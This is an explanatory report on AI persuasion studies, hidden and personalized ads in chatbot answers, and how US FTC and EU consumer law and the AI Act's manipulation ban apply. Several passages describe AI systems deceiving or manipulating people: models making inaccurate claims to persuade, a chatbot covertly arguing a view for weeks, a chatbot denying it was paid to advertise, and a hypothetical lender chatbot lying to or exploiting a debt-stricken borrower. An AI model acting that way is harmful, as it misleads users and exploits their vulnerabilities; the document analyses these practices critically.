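The instruction to use facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The most persuasive combination the researchers identified moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

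The models' false claims did not seem to make them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Their results fit the idea that a model makes more mistakes when pressed for more facts. If so, a more reliable model could persuade people just as well using accurate claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, repeated the finding with newer models and stronger human persuaders. They compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

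The AI wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. The researchers then limited its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's. Under those limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

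This resembles the propaganda Ellul expected, which persuades largely through the amount of information. It is also hard to call this rational persuasion if people can't examine the evidence. Few people will check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, even if they could check any one of them. The participants were also poor at sensing which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This objection would be weaker if all 37 claims were true, but the model could still have chosen only those that favoured its side.

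Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. AI persuasion can therefore leave people better informed than the campaigning it replaces, depending on the model and its operator's instructions.

Facts were less useful for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Ellul thought modern propaganda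 aimed at action more than belief, and a campaign with that aim may have less use for well-informed argument.

### Personalization

Alexander worried about a chatbot that targets the points a person is least certain about. The large 2025 experiments offer little evidence that information about a person helps much. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. The Zurich draft likewise found almost no difference between personalized and generic comments.

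Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it.

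That figure combines the effects of personalization and of replacing a human with an AI. To isolate personalization, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the personal information. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large effect of personalization or none. Each of the two AI groups had only about 150 debates.

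The design of Salvi and colleagues' experiment may also have made personalization more useful. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its argument carefully, and knowing about the opponent might have helped. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation has less need to choose, because one of them may suit the listener anyway. Salvi and colleagues also told participants which side to argue, whereas people in the 2025 British experiments discussed their own opinions.

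*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the research on personalized persuasion as conflicting and suggests that differences in how researchers use personal information may explain the conflict. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they were matched to readers' psychological profiles. Their studies had 1,788 participants in all.

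Even the "non-personalized" chatbots in these experiments responded to what people typed. If someone objects that a policy costs too much, the chatbot can talk about cost without knowing the person's age or party. That is already a form of personalization, and it may account for some of the advantage of conversations over written messages. Adding a profile to a conversation had little effect, but this doesn't show how much of a conversation's effect comes from the chatbot adapting its replies to the person.

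### From paid conversations to ordinary life

In all these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of that money goes on reaching people.

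The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that people are easy to persuade, even when they are listening. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that we compare new claims with what we already believe and consider whether to trust the source. In his view, mass propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they are already inclined to think. In 2023, Mercier, Simon and Sacha Altay made a related argument about generative AI: false stories were already plentiful and often good enough for the people who wanted them, so a larger or better supply would make little difference.

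Goldstein's survey partly supports the view that better writing adds little to propaganda's persuasiveness, since readers already found real propaganda with grammatical errors persuasive. But they also accepted unfamiliar claims rather easily, which fits less well with Mercier's view that listeners are wary. The survey gave them no reason to check the claims and no chance to hear the other side.

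Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and people in one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

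The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if the question had been a ballot proposal, hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When the chatbot did raise it, it had little room to argue. Passages naming basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open-persuasion group.

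Timing may explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but hidden arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. In the 2026 comparison with expert humans, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Velez and colleagues found a larger-than-average effect among people who had an opening for hidden persuasion in the 24 hours before the survey, but at 0.099 it was still far below 0.36.

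The chatbot's persuasion was subtle but still detectable. The people it tried to persuade were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. More forceful persuasion would probably have been more effective but also easier to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public soon found out.

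The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change millions of minds with one hidden instruction. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. A hidden attempt to influence people is unacceptable even if it fails, because the users still received arguments that someone had secretly chosen for them, just as readers of an unpopular DC Weekly article were still reading a fake newspaper.

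Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such an instruction by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for political changes in its answers, much like checking the ARD article against the full poll. A single reply may look fair, and its bias may show only when it is compared with the replies that other users get or that the chatbot gave last month.

### A word for persuasion one dislikes

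Edward Bernays, a founder of modern public relations, remarked in 1923 that people call advocacy "education" when they believe in the cause and "propaganda" when they don't. If he was right, whether someone calls well-made content propaganda depends mostly on what they think of the cause.

The list of techniques used in the SemEval contest partly supports this complaint. Its example of "repetition" comes from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, and one example of name-calling is the World Health Organization describing the coronavirus as "Public Enemy Number 1". A classifier that finds these passages has worked correctly, but few people would want a platform to remove them. Stanley can explain the difference, because King used emotion to serve equality. But to apply his account, a moderator has to decide which ideals a speech serves, and political opponents will often disagree about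 that.

Bernays's complaint applies less to rules about concealment. Someone can support Ukraine and still accept that a fake newspaper arguing for Ukraine would deceive its readers about who runs it. Meta can remove fake accounts on both sides of a dispute without deciding who is right. Such a rule can do harm, since a dissident may need a false name for protection, but that harm doesn't depend on whether the content is good.

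A party could also use AI without fake accounts. Suppose it gives 5,000 real supporters a tool that writes each of them a different post, in their own style, about why they support a new hospital. The supporters agree with the posts and publish them under their own names. The posts are accurate, and a rule centred on fake accounts would not clearly cover them. The party's supporters and opponents may disagree about whether this is organising or propaganda, but both can ask whether readers would think that 5,000 people had written the posts themselves. A note that the party's tool wrote the post would correct that impression without weakening the argument for the hospital.

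## Advertising law and ads in chatbot answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of damp in a small bathroom. The chatbot advises them to run the fan for longer, wipe the walls after a shower and check for leaks. It then recommends a particular dehumidifier that suits the size of the room and has good independent reviews. All of this is true, but the manufacturer paid for the recommendation and the chatbot doesn't mention it.

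People usually recognise an advert by its position on the page, its slogans or its enthusiasm, and this one has none of those markers. It is also more useful than most adverts, and the buyer may be delighted with the dehumidifier.

### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI search

OpenAI says it keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled ad below an answer. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot change its answers. ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it to ask about it. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

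OpenAI selects ads in ChatGPT based on what the user is discussing, the text of each ad and the advertisers' bids. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. If personalization is on, the system may also use past chats and memories; otherwise, it uses only the current chat. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

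Under this arrangement, the dehumidifier would appear in a labelled box under the advice about damp, and the advice would be the same if nobody had bought the space. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which chat with users on a business's behalf after they click on its ad. It introduced them in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

Google is testing ads that appear closer to the answer. Its *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes two formats in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. When AI Mode lists recommendations, such as language apps for a trip, an advertiser's app can appear in the list as a "Highlighted Answer". In the other format, Google's Gemini model writes an ad to suit one person's question, such as how to make a house smell like a spa. Both carry the label "Sponsored" and include what Google calls an "independent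 AI explainer" about the product.

The independence of such an explainer is doubtful. For a separate shopping format, Google promises retailers that Gemini will highlight "why your product may be the right choice", whereas a neutral adviser would also mention reasons to choose something else.

### An experiment with ads inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that wove ads into its answers. The system identified the conversation's topic and inferred a profile of the user from their messages. It then randomly picked one of ten products for that topic and instructed a language model to work the product subtly into its reply.

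The researchers recruited American adults online and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. The final sample of 179 people used the chatbot for about half an hour for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Of these, 57 saw no ads, 61 saw unlabelled ads, and 58 saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the reply. The paper's breakdown leaves out the other three. About half of each group used GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4o, a newer and more capable model.

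In the groups that got ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but many did not realise these were adverts. One person noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people who got the "Sponsored" label said they hadn't noticed it. Tang, Sun and colleagues put the share who did notice it at 51.7% in their slides for *Ads That Talk Back*, published on the US Federal Trade Commission's website.

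With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads, and some mistook the advertising links for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every scale, although it still scored higher than the ad-free version on credibility and helpfulness. Across all groups, 120 people tended to trust the chatbot, and 22 said that ads and product placement had reduced their trust. Most of the criticism came after the questionnaire turned to advertising, when 26 people named manipulation as a drawback.

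Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings may be due to chance. The study relied mainly on what people said about the chatbot and did not measure purchases. The chatbot advertised in every reply where an ad was even remotely relevant, an average of nearly eight times per conversation, so occasional ads might be harder to spot.

Unlike the dehumidifier, the products in the experiment were chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be the best ones for the user. Sometimes they plainly made the answer worse, as when the chatbot wrote one participant a cover letter in which the applicant, a teacher, enthused about using the design service Canva. The experiment is good evidence that people can like an answer more when it contains hidden ads, but it doesn't show what happens when the advertised product is a good choice.

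*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) advises users to look out for unfamiliar brands and sudden changes of tone. This advice could soon be as unreliable as looking for spelling mistakes in scam emails, because famous companies can buy ads too and a better model can avoid the change of tone.

### Deception under US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser intended to deceive.

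The hidden payment for the dehumidifier meets all three conditions. The chatbot omitted that the manufacturer had paid. A reasonable person who asks for advice about damp would probably assume that the chatbot chose the product on its merits. Many people would compare other models first if they knew about the payment, so the omission is material.

A paid recommendation can mislead the buyer even if the chatbot would have recommended the same dehumidifier without being paid. The buyer would then have lost nothing on this occasion, but had no way to know that and relied on the chatbot to be impartial. The FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking that it is independent or impartial, even if its claims about the product are true. *The Luring Test*, a 2023 article by FTC staff, applied the same idea to generative AI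 and said that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering an answer towards a product. Staff articles are not binding, but this one follows from the older policy.

Better writing strengthens the case against a hidden ad because it makes people more likely to mistake the ad for ordinary advice. People who make that mistake have failed to detect the ad, but the recommendation is still an undisclosed ad.

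A label solves the problem only if people see it. Under the 1983 statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and about half of Tang's participants missed the label. That is strong evidence against a small link in the corner of a reply that mixes advice with advertising, but much weaker evidence about a separate box below the answer, which the researchers did not test. Tang and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight the sponsored part of a reply and let users ask why they are seeing it. At the very least, a chatbot should answer that question truthfully. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

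### Boasts and injuries

US law is more lenient towards crude boasting than towards precise claims. The FTC generally ignores "puffery", meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, so an advertiser can call a dehumidifier the best friend a bathroom ever had. A chatbot that has been given the size of the room might instead say "this is the right model for your bathroom". That statement is calmer and more useful, but it has to be true because the user may reasonably believe that the chatbot has compared the options.

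The FTC can also act against a practice that is unfair but not deceptive. Under a test that Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose the chatbot labels the recommendation clearly, but an equally good dehumidifier costs $40 less. If 100,000 people buy the sponsored model, together they spend $4 million more than they needed to. The FTC can count a small loss to many people as a substantial injury. But the buyers saw the label and could have compared prices, so they could probably have avoided the loss. If the sponsored model were also the cheapest, there would be no such injury.

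| Rule | What the FTC looks for | Effect of better writing | Effect of a better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Does not cure a hidden payment | Makes claims about the product true, but does not cure a hidden payment |
| Ads must be recognizable | Whether consumers can tell that it is an ad | Can make the ad harder to recognise | None |
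| Puffery | Whether ordinary consumers take the claim seriously | Can turn a harmless boast into a claim that must be true | Makes such a claim easier to support |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Can make the injury harder to avoid | Reduces the injury and adds benefits |

A well-made ad can break any of these rules. Improvement counts for much only under the unfairness test, and it has to be in what the buyer gets for the money, so a more eloquent ad for the same overpriced dehumidifier doesn't count.

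### An audience of one

When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC judges it by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. In its 1983 statement, the agency said it would consider doctors' knowledge when judging a prescription drug ad aimed at them. It also warned that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures.

A chatbot can write an ad for a single person. The FTC could judge that ad by its likely effect on the general public, but it would then ignore the information the chatbot used to make the ad persuasive. If the FTC considered only the actual recipient, "reasonable" would no longer limit the seller's liability, because the seller would be responsible for any misunderstanding, however odd.

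The FTC has long tried to avoid that result. In a 1963 case, it said that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because "a few misguided souls" might believe that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. A baker who advertises to a whole city reaches those people by accident. A chatbot that has learned from someone's messages that they hold this belief could target them with expensive Danish pastries from Ohio, so that the seller is deliberately exploiting the belief, even though it is still unreasonable.

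A workable compromise would be to define the group by the information the system used. Tang and colleagues give a sample instruction to advertise an iPhone to John, aged 32, by appealing to his interest in technology and finance. The FTC could ask how a reasonable person with those interests would understand the ad. If the system had instead chosen its words because John was worried about debt, the FTC would ask the same about a reasonable person with that worry. The pastry buyers would also be a group, defined by the mistake the seller had used to find them.

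This approach requires a record of what each ad said and which facts about the consumer shaped it. To find out what an ad conveys, the FTC can show it to a sample of consumers and ask them. If only John saw the ad, investigators need that record before they can choose a suitable sample.

### The average consumer in Europe

European law also matters to chatbot companies. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that, starting at the end of August, businesses in Europe could buy ChatGPT ads directly. According to its help page, personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but an ad can still match the conversation it appears in.

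The benchmark in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of care expected of a trader and is likely to materially distort that consumer's economic behaviour. If the trader targets a group, authorities consider its average member, much as the FTC does. Like US law, the directive allows obvious exaggeration.

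The directive gives extra protection to people who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If a practice is likely to distort only their behaviour, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, authorities judge it by its effect on the average member of that group, even if the trader did not target them. If a company's software has inferred that a user is easily frightened, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect of a frightening ad.

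Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, authorities may apply the test to a highly personalized practice from the perspective of the single person who received it. The guidance also recognizes that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, so it could cover a normally cautious man who has just lost his job. Courts do not have to follow the guidance, but it goes further than the FTC's group rule.

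Companies can avoid some of these cases by choosing not to advertise. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. This requires the system to recognise when someone is vulnerable, and a less scrupulous company could use the same ability to show ads when users are least likely to refuse.

The hidden dehumidifier ad would probably be illegal in the EU, without having to show that the user was vulnerable. The directive has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, which since 2019 has included search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Whether a chatbot's advice about damp counts as "search results" is debatable. But the directive also forbids traders to hide the commercial purpose of a practice if this is likely to affect an average consumer's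 decision, and that rule isn't limited to search results.

### Cognitive biases and Compass Banca

A reasonably careful person can still make predictable mistakes. For instance, people may choose differently when a seller presents the same options in a different order. If the average consumer were perfectly rational, an ad that exploited such a bias could never mislead or pressure that consumer, and the law would hardly restrict it.

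The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority called this an aggressive practice because it thought presenting the two together could make customers believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. The Italian court hearing the bank's challenge asked the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should take account of research on the limits of human rationality.

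The Court kept the existing definition of the average consumer but held that constraints such as cognitive biases may still impair that consumer's decisions. It also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically aggressive or unfair. An authority has to look at the circumstances and establish that a bias was likely to distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person.

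The ruling matters for accurate, well-made ads, since an ad can exploit a bias without making a false claim. A chatbot might mention a $900 dehumidifier first so that the sponsored one at $400 looks cheap. Both prices are correct. After *Compass Banca*, a company cannot defend this simply by saying that the average consumer is immune to such effects. But an authority would need evidence that the order of the prices made enough difference to matter, and a user who asked to see the most expensive model first would have little to complain about. (The EU's AI Act has a separate ban on certain manipulative techniques.)

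### Advertising as information

OpenAI tells businesses that its ads are "relevant, helpful messages". "Advertising as Information", a 1974 article by the economist Phillip Nelson, is the best-known theoretical defence of this view. It distinguishes qualities that people can check before buying a product, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they discover only by using it, such as the taste of a brand of coffee.

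For the first kind, an advertiser gains little by lying, because shoppers will find out before they pay. For the second kind, shoppers can't check the claims in advance, and Nelson did not expect them to believe everything they read. He argued that they can still learn from the fact that a brand advertises at all, because advertising brings in first-time buyers, who are worth more to a company whose product is good enough to make them come back.

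Suppose each packet of coffee earns its seller $5 before advertising costs. A customer who likes the coffee buys ten packets, worth $50 to the seller, and a customer who dislikes it buys one. If winning a new customer costs $20 in advertising, the seller of good coffee makes $30 per customer and the seller of bad coffee loses $15. Only the good brand can afford to keep advertising, so a heavily advertised brand is probably a good one.

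Personalization helps one part of this defence by putting information in front of people who can use it. Someone with a damp bathroom learns about a suitable dehumidifier, and people with dry bathrooms don't see the ad. But personalization also weakens the sign of quality that Nelson thought advertising gave shoppers. If better targeting cuts the cost of winning a coffee drinker from $20 to $2, the seller of bad coffee makes $3 per customer and can afford to advertise too. The good brand could outbid the bad one for a particular place, but a chatbot can place ads in millions of conversations. Shoppers also can't tell from a private message how much a brand is spending.

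Nelson's argument doesn't support hidden advertising. If it is useful to know that a company advertises, a chatbot that disguises the ad as advice withholds that information. His argument is also stronger for products people buy repeatedly, such as coffee, than for those they seldom buy twice, such as dehumidifiers.

### Advertising and desire

The person with the damp bathroom had a problem before any company advertised to them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith was more concerned with wants that advertising creates. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he described a "dependence effect", in which the process that satisfies people's wants also creates them. Economists often justify producing more goods on the grounds that people want them, but Galbraith argued that this justification fails if people want the goods only because producers spent money to create that want.

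Friedrich Hayek answered in a 1961 article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'". He argued that nearly all our wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, come from the society around us. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He also argued that each producer tries to influence what consumers want but no single producer determines it, because competitors, neighbours and the rest of the culture influence them too.

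Hayek's reply about novels is convincing, and personalization does not affect it. A taste for opera that someone picks up from a chatbot can be as valuable as one they pick up from a friend. His point about competing influences is more vulnerable. If one chatbot helps a person choose meals, clothes, holidays and presents, it can influence many decisions that used to have separate influences. Competition between advertisers would not fully replace those influences, because advertisers might all encourage the user to buy something and compete only over the brand.

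Galbraith and Hayek were arguing mainly about the economy as a whole. Two philosophers later considered whether advertising interferes with a person's autonomy, roughly their control over their own choices. Robert Arrington defended advertisers in "Advertising and Behavior Control" (1982), arguing that a desire prompted by an ad can still be a person's own if they accept it on reflection. On his view, someone who buys hair dye after seeing an ad, and is content with wanting to look younger, has not lost any autonomy.

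Arrington also set a demanding standard for control. To control someone's action, a person must intend it, their intention must bring it about, and they must also intend to ensure that all the conditions necessary for it are in place. Ordinary advertisers don't meet the third requirement. A poster for hair dye depends on being seen by people who already want to look younger, and its makers can't respond if someone worries about the price.

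A chatbot that sells hair dye can ask what bothers the user about their appearance, answer their objection about price and wait until payday before mentioning the dye again. Google is already adding checkout to some of its AI Mode offers, which removes another obstacle to buying. The user can still refuse, so this isn't complete control even by Arrington's definition. But his argument relied partly on how little a traditional advertiser could know or arrange, and personalization weakens that part.

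Roger Crisp replied to Arrington in "Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire" (1987). He argued that accepting a desire is not enough to make it autonomous, because people may accept it only because they don't know how they came to have it. Most people also don't want to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. Crisp did not regard a desire as autonomous if the person would reject it on learning how an advertiser had produced it. He did not object to ads that simply inform people and leave them to decide.

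Crisp's test can be too strict, since a person might resent even a harmless sales technique on learning about it. It is still useful because it distinguishes a chatbot that uses a user's profile to choose a suitable product from one that uses it to choose the kind of appeal the user will find hardest to resist. Choosing a suitable product strengthens Nelson's claim that a relevant ad is information, while tailoring the appeal strengthens Crisp's objection, even if every word of the appeal is true.

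Suppose the chatbot recommends a compact dehumidifier because the user once mentioned having a tiny bathroom. Few people would mind learning the reason, and many would be pleased. Now suppose it adds that visitors notice the smell of damp, because the user's past chats show a fear of what other people think of them. The remark may be accurate, but many people would be angry to learn why the chatbot made it. Both ads would carry the same "Sponsored" label. To tell the ads apart, the user would also need to know which personal facts shaped each one, and whether the chatbot used those facts to choose the dehumidifier or the argument for it.

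## The EU ban on manipulative AI techniques

The remark about visitors noticing the damp may be manipulative, but it would almost certainly not break the ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act. The ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and buying a dehumidifier out of embarrassment is far less serious than that. The ban covers politics, health and private life as well as advertising, and violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

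The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) and has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that relies on subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. It applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

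The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each element of the ban. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

### The elements of the ban

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, while deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the European Commission takes them to be techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit a person's biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two.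 Without those amendments, a company could have avoided the ban by using messages that people consciously perceive.

The ban can cover manipulation that no human intended, despite the word "purposefully". A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because answers that use them get better ratings from human raters. But the Commission would not apply the ban to incidental manipulation if the provider had taken appropriate precautions. It takes a similar view of a chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident.

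The distortion has to be substantial. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. The last requirement is demanding because few people know how a chatbot chose its arguments for them. The Commission also notes that, under the Court's consumer case law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. As in consumer law, authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but could consider the effect on one specific person if the manipulation was highly personalized.

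The next element concerns what the person would have decided without the technique. In the Act, the words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm but not to the changed decision, so the ban, read literally, seems to require proof that somebody actually decided differently. But the Commission, by analogy with consumer law, considers it enough that the technique is likely to change decisions or capable of doing so.

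The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission lists factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the effect on each individual must be significant. Small losses to many people would therefore probably not be enough, although the US Federal Trade Commission can count them as a substantial injury.

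### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Like the first ban, it requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the vulnerability already reduces that ability.

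The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than it may seem. The European Commission includes extreme poverty and accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits lonely people might still break the first ban.

One of its examples is an algorithm that finds people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble and shows them adverts for predatory financial products. The adverts don't have to be false for the example to apply. A bank may still use a customer's financial situation to decide on a loan, if it complies with the relevant laws and designs the system to protect and support vulnerable customers.

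### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence that may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The persuader gives accurate and relevant information, explains what the AI system is for and helps people judge for themselves. The Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert influence that exploits weaknesses and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This description combines several philosophical accounts of manipulation, and it works best when those accounts agree on a case. In one of the Commission's examples, a shop secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This counts as manipulation under nearly every account because it is hidden, exploitative and bad for the customer.

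Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This disclosure makes a breach of the ban less likely but does not rule one out. The Commission treats such notices as a way to reduce deception, but points out that people may be unable to resist an influence even when they are aware of it.

Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a language course that uses subliminal cues to help people learn faster, and says it is not manipulative if learners know about the cues and freely agree to them.

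Personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself. The Commission accepts adverts that use AI to match people's preferences. It regards compliance with data protection and consumer law as a sign that an advertiser's persuasion is lawful. It objects to messages that use personal data or individual vulnerabilities to influence people in ways that cause significant harm.

Data protection law requires the user's free and informed consent for some personalized adverts. But agreeing to let a company use one's data is different from agreeing to be pressured in a particular way.

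### A loan sold with lies, then with facts

Suppose a woman tells a lender's chatbot that she is behind with her rent, owes more on her credit cards than she can repay and lies awake worrying about eviction. After rent and food, she has €100 a month left. The chatbot offers her €3,000 over two years at 40% annual interest. She would have to pay about €184 a month, €84 more than she has left, and about €4,400 in total.

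In the first version, the chatbot falsely tells her that the offer ends at midnight, that no other lender will accept her and that she can pause the payments whenever she likes.

The lender then removes the lies. The chatbot now tells her that she could have the money tomorrow, that it would clear her arrears and that tenants who stay in arrears can lose their homes. It also gives the interest rate and the monthly payment. Everything it tells her is true and relevant. But it begins with eviction because she has told it that this keeps her awake, and it never compares the payment with the €100 she has left.

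| Element | False claims | Only true and relevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Yes, deception | Arguable: the chatbot exploits her fear, and its silence about the shortfall may mislead her |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Yes, she is wrong about the deadline, her alternatives and the payments | Disputed: she knows the price, but fear may stop her from working out whether she can afford it |
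| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Likely if she would have waited or looked elsewhere | Hard to show, because she needed money anyway |
| Significant harm | Reasonably likely | Reasonably likely |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Applies if her debts count as a specific economic situation and the chatbot used them to distort her behaviour | The same, but the distortion is harder to prove |

The likely harm is the same in both versions because it comes from the loan. If she defaults, she could fall deeper into debt and lose her home, which would be serious and hard to reverse.

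An investigator can prove the lies from a transcript, but a transcript of the second version looks like competent advice, so the investigator has to find out how the system chose its words. If the lender's records show that the system learned to mention eviction to frightened people because they then borrow more often, that is good evidence of a manipulative technique. Without those records, it may be impossible to show that the lender is breaking the law.

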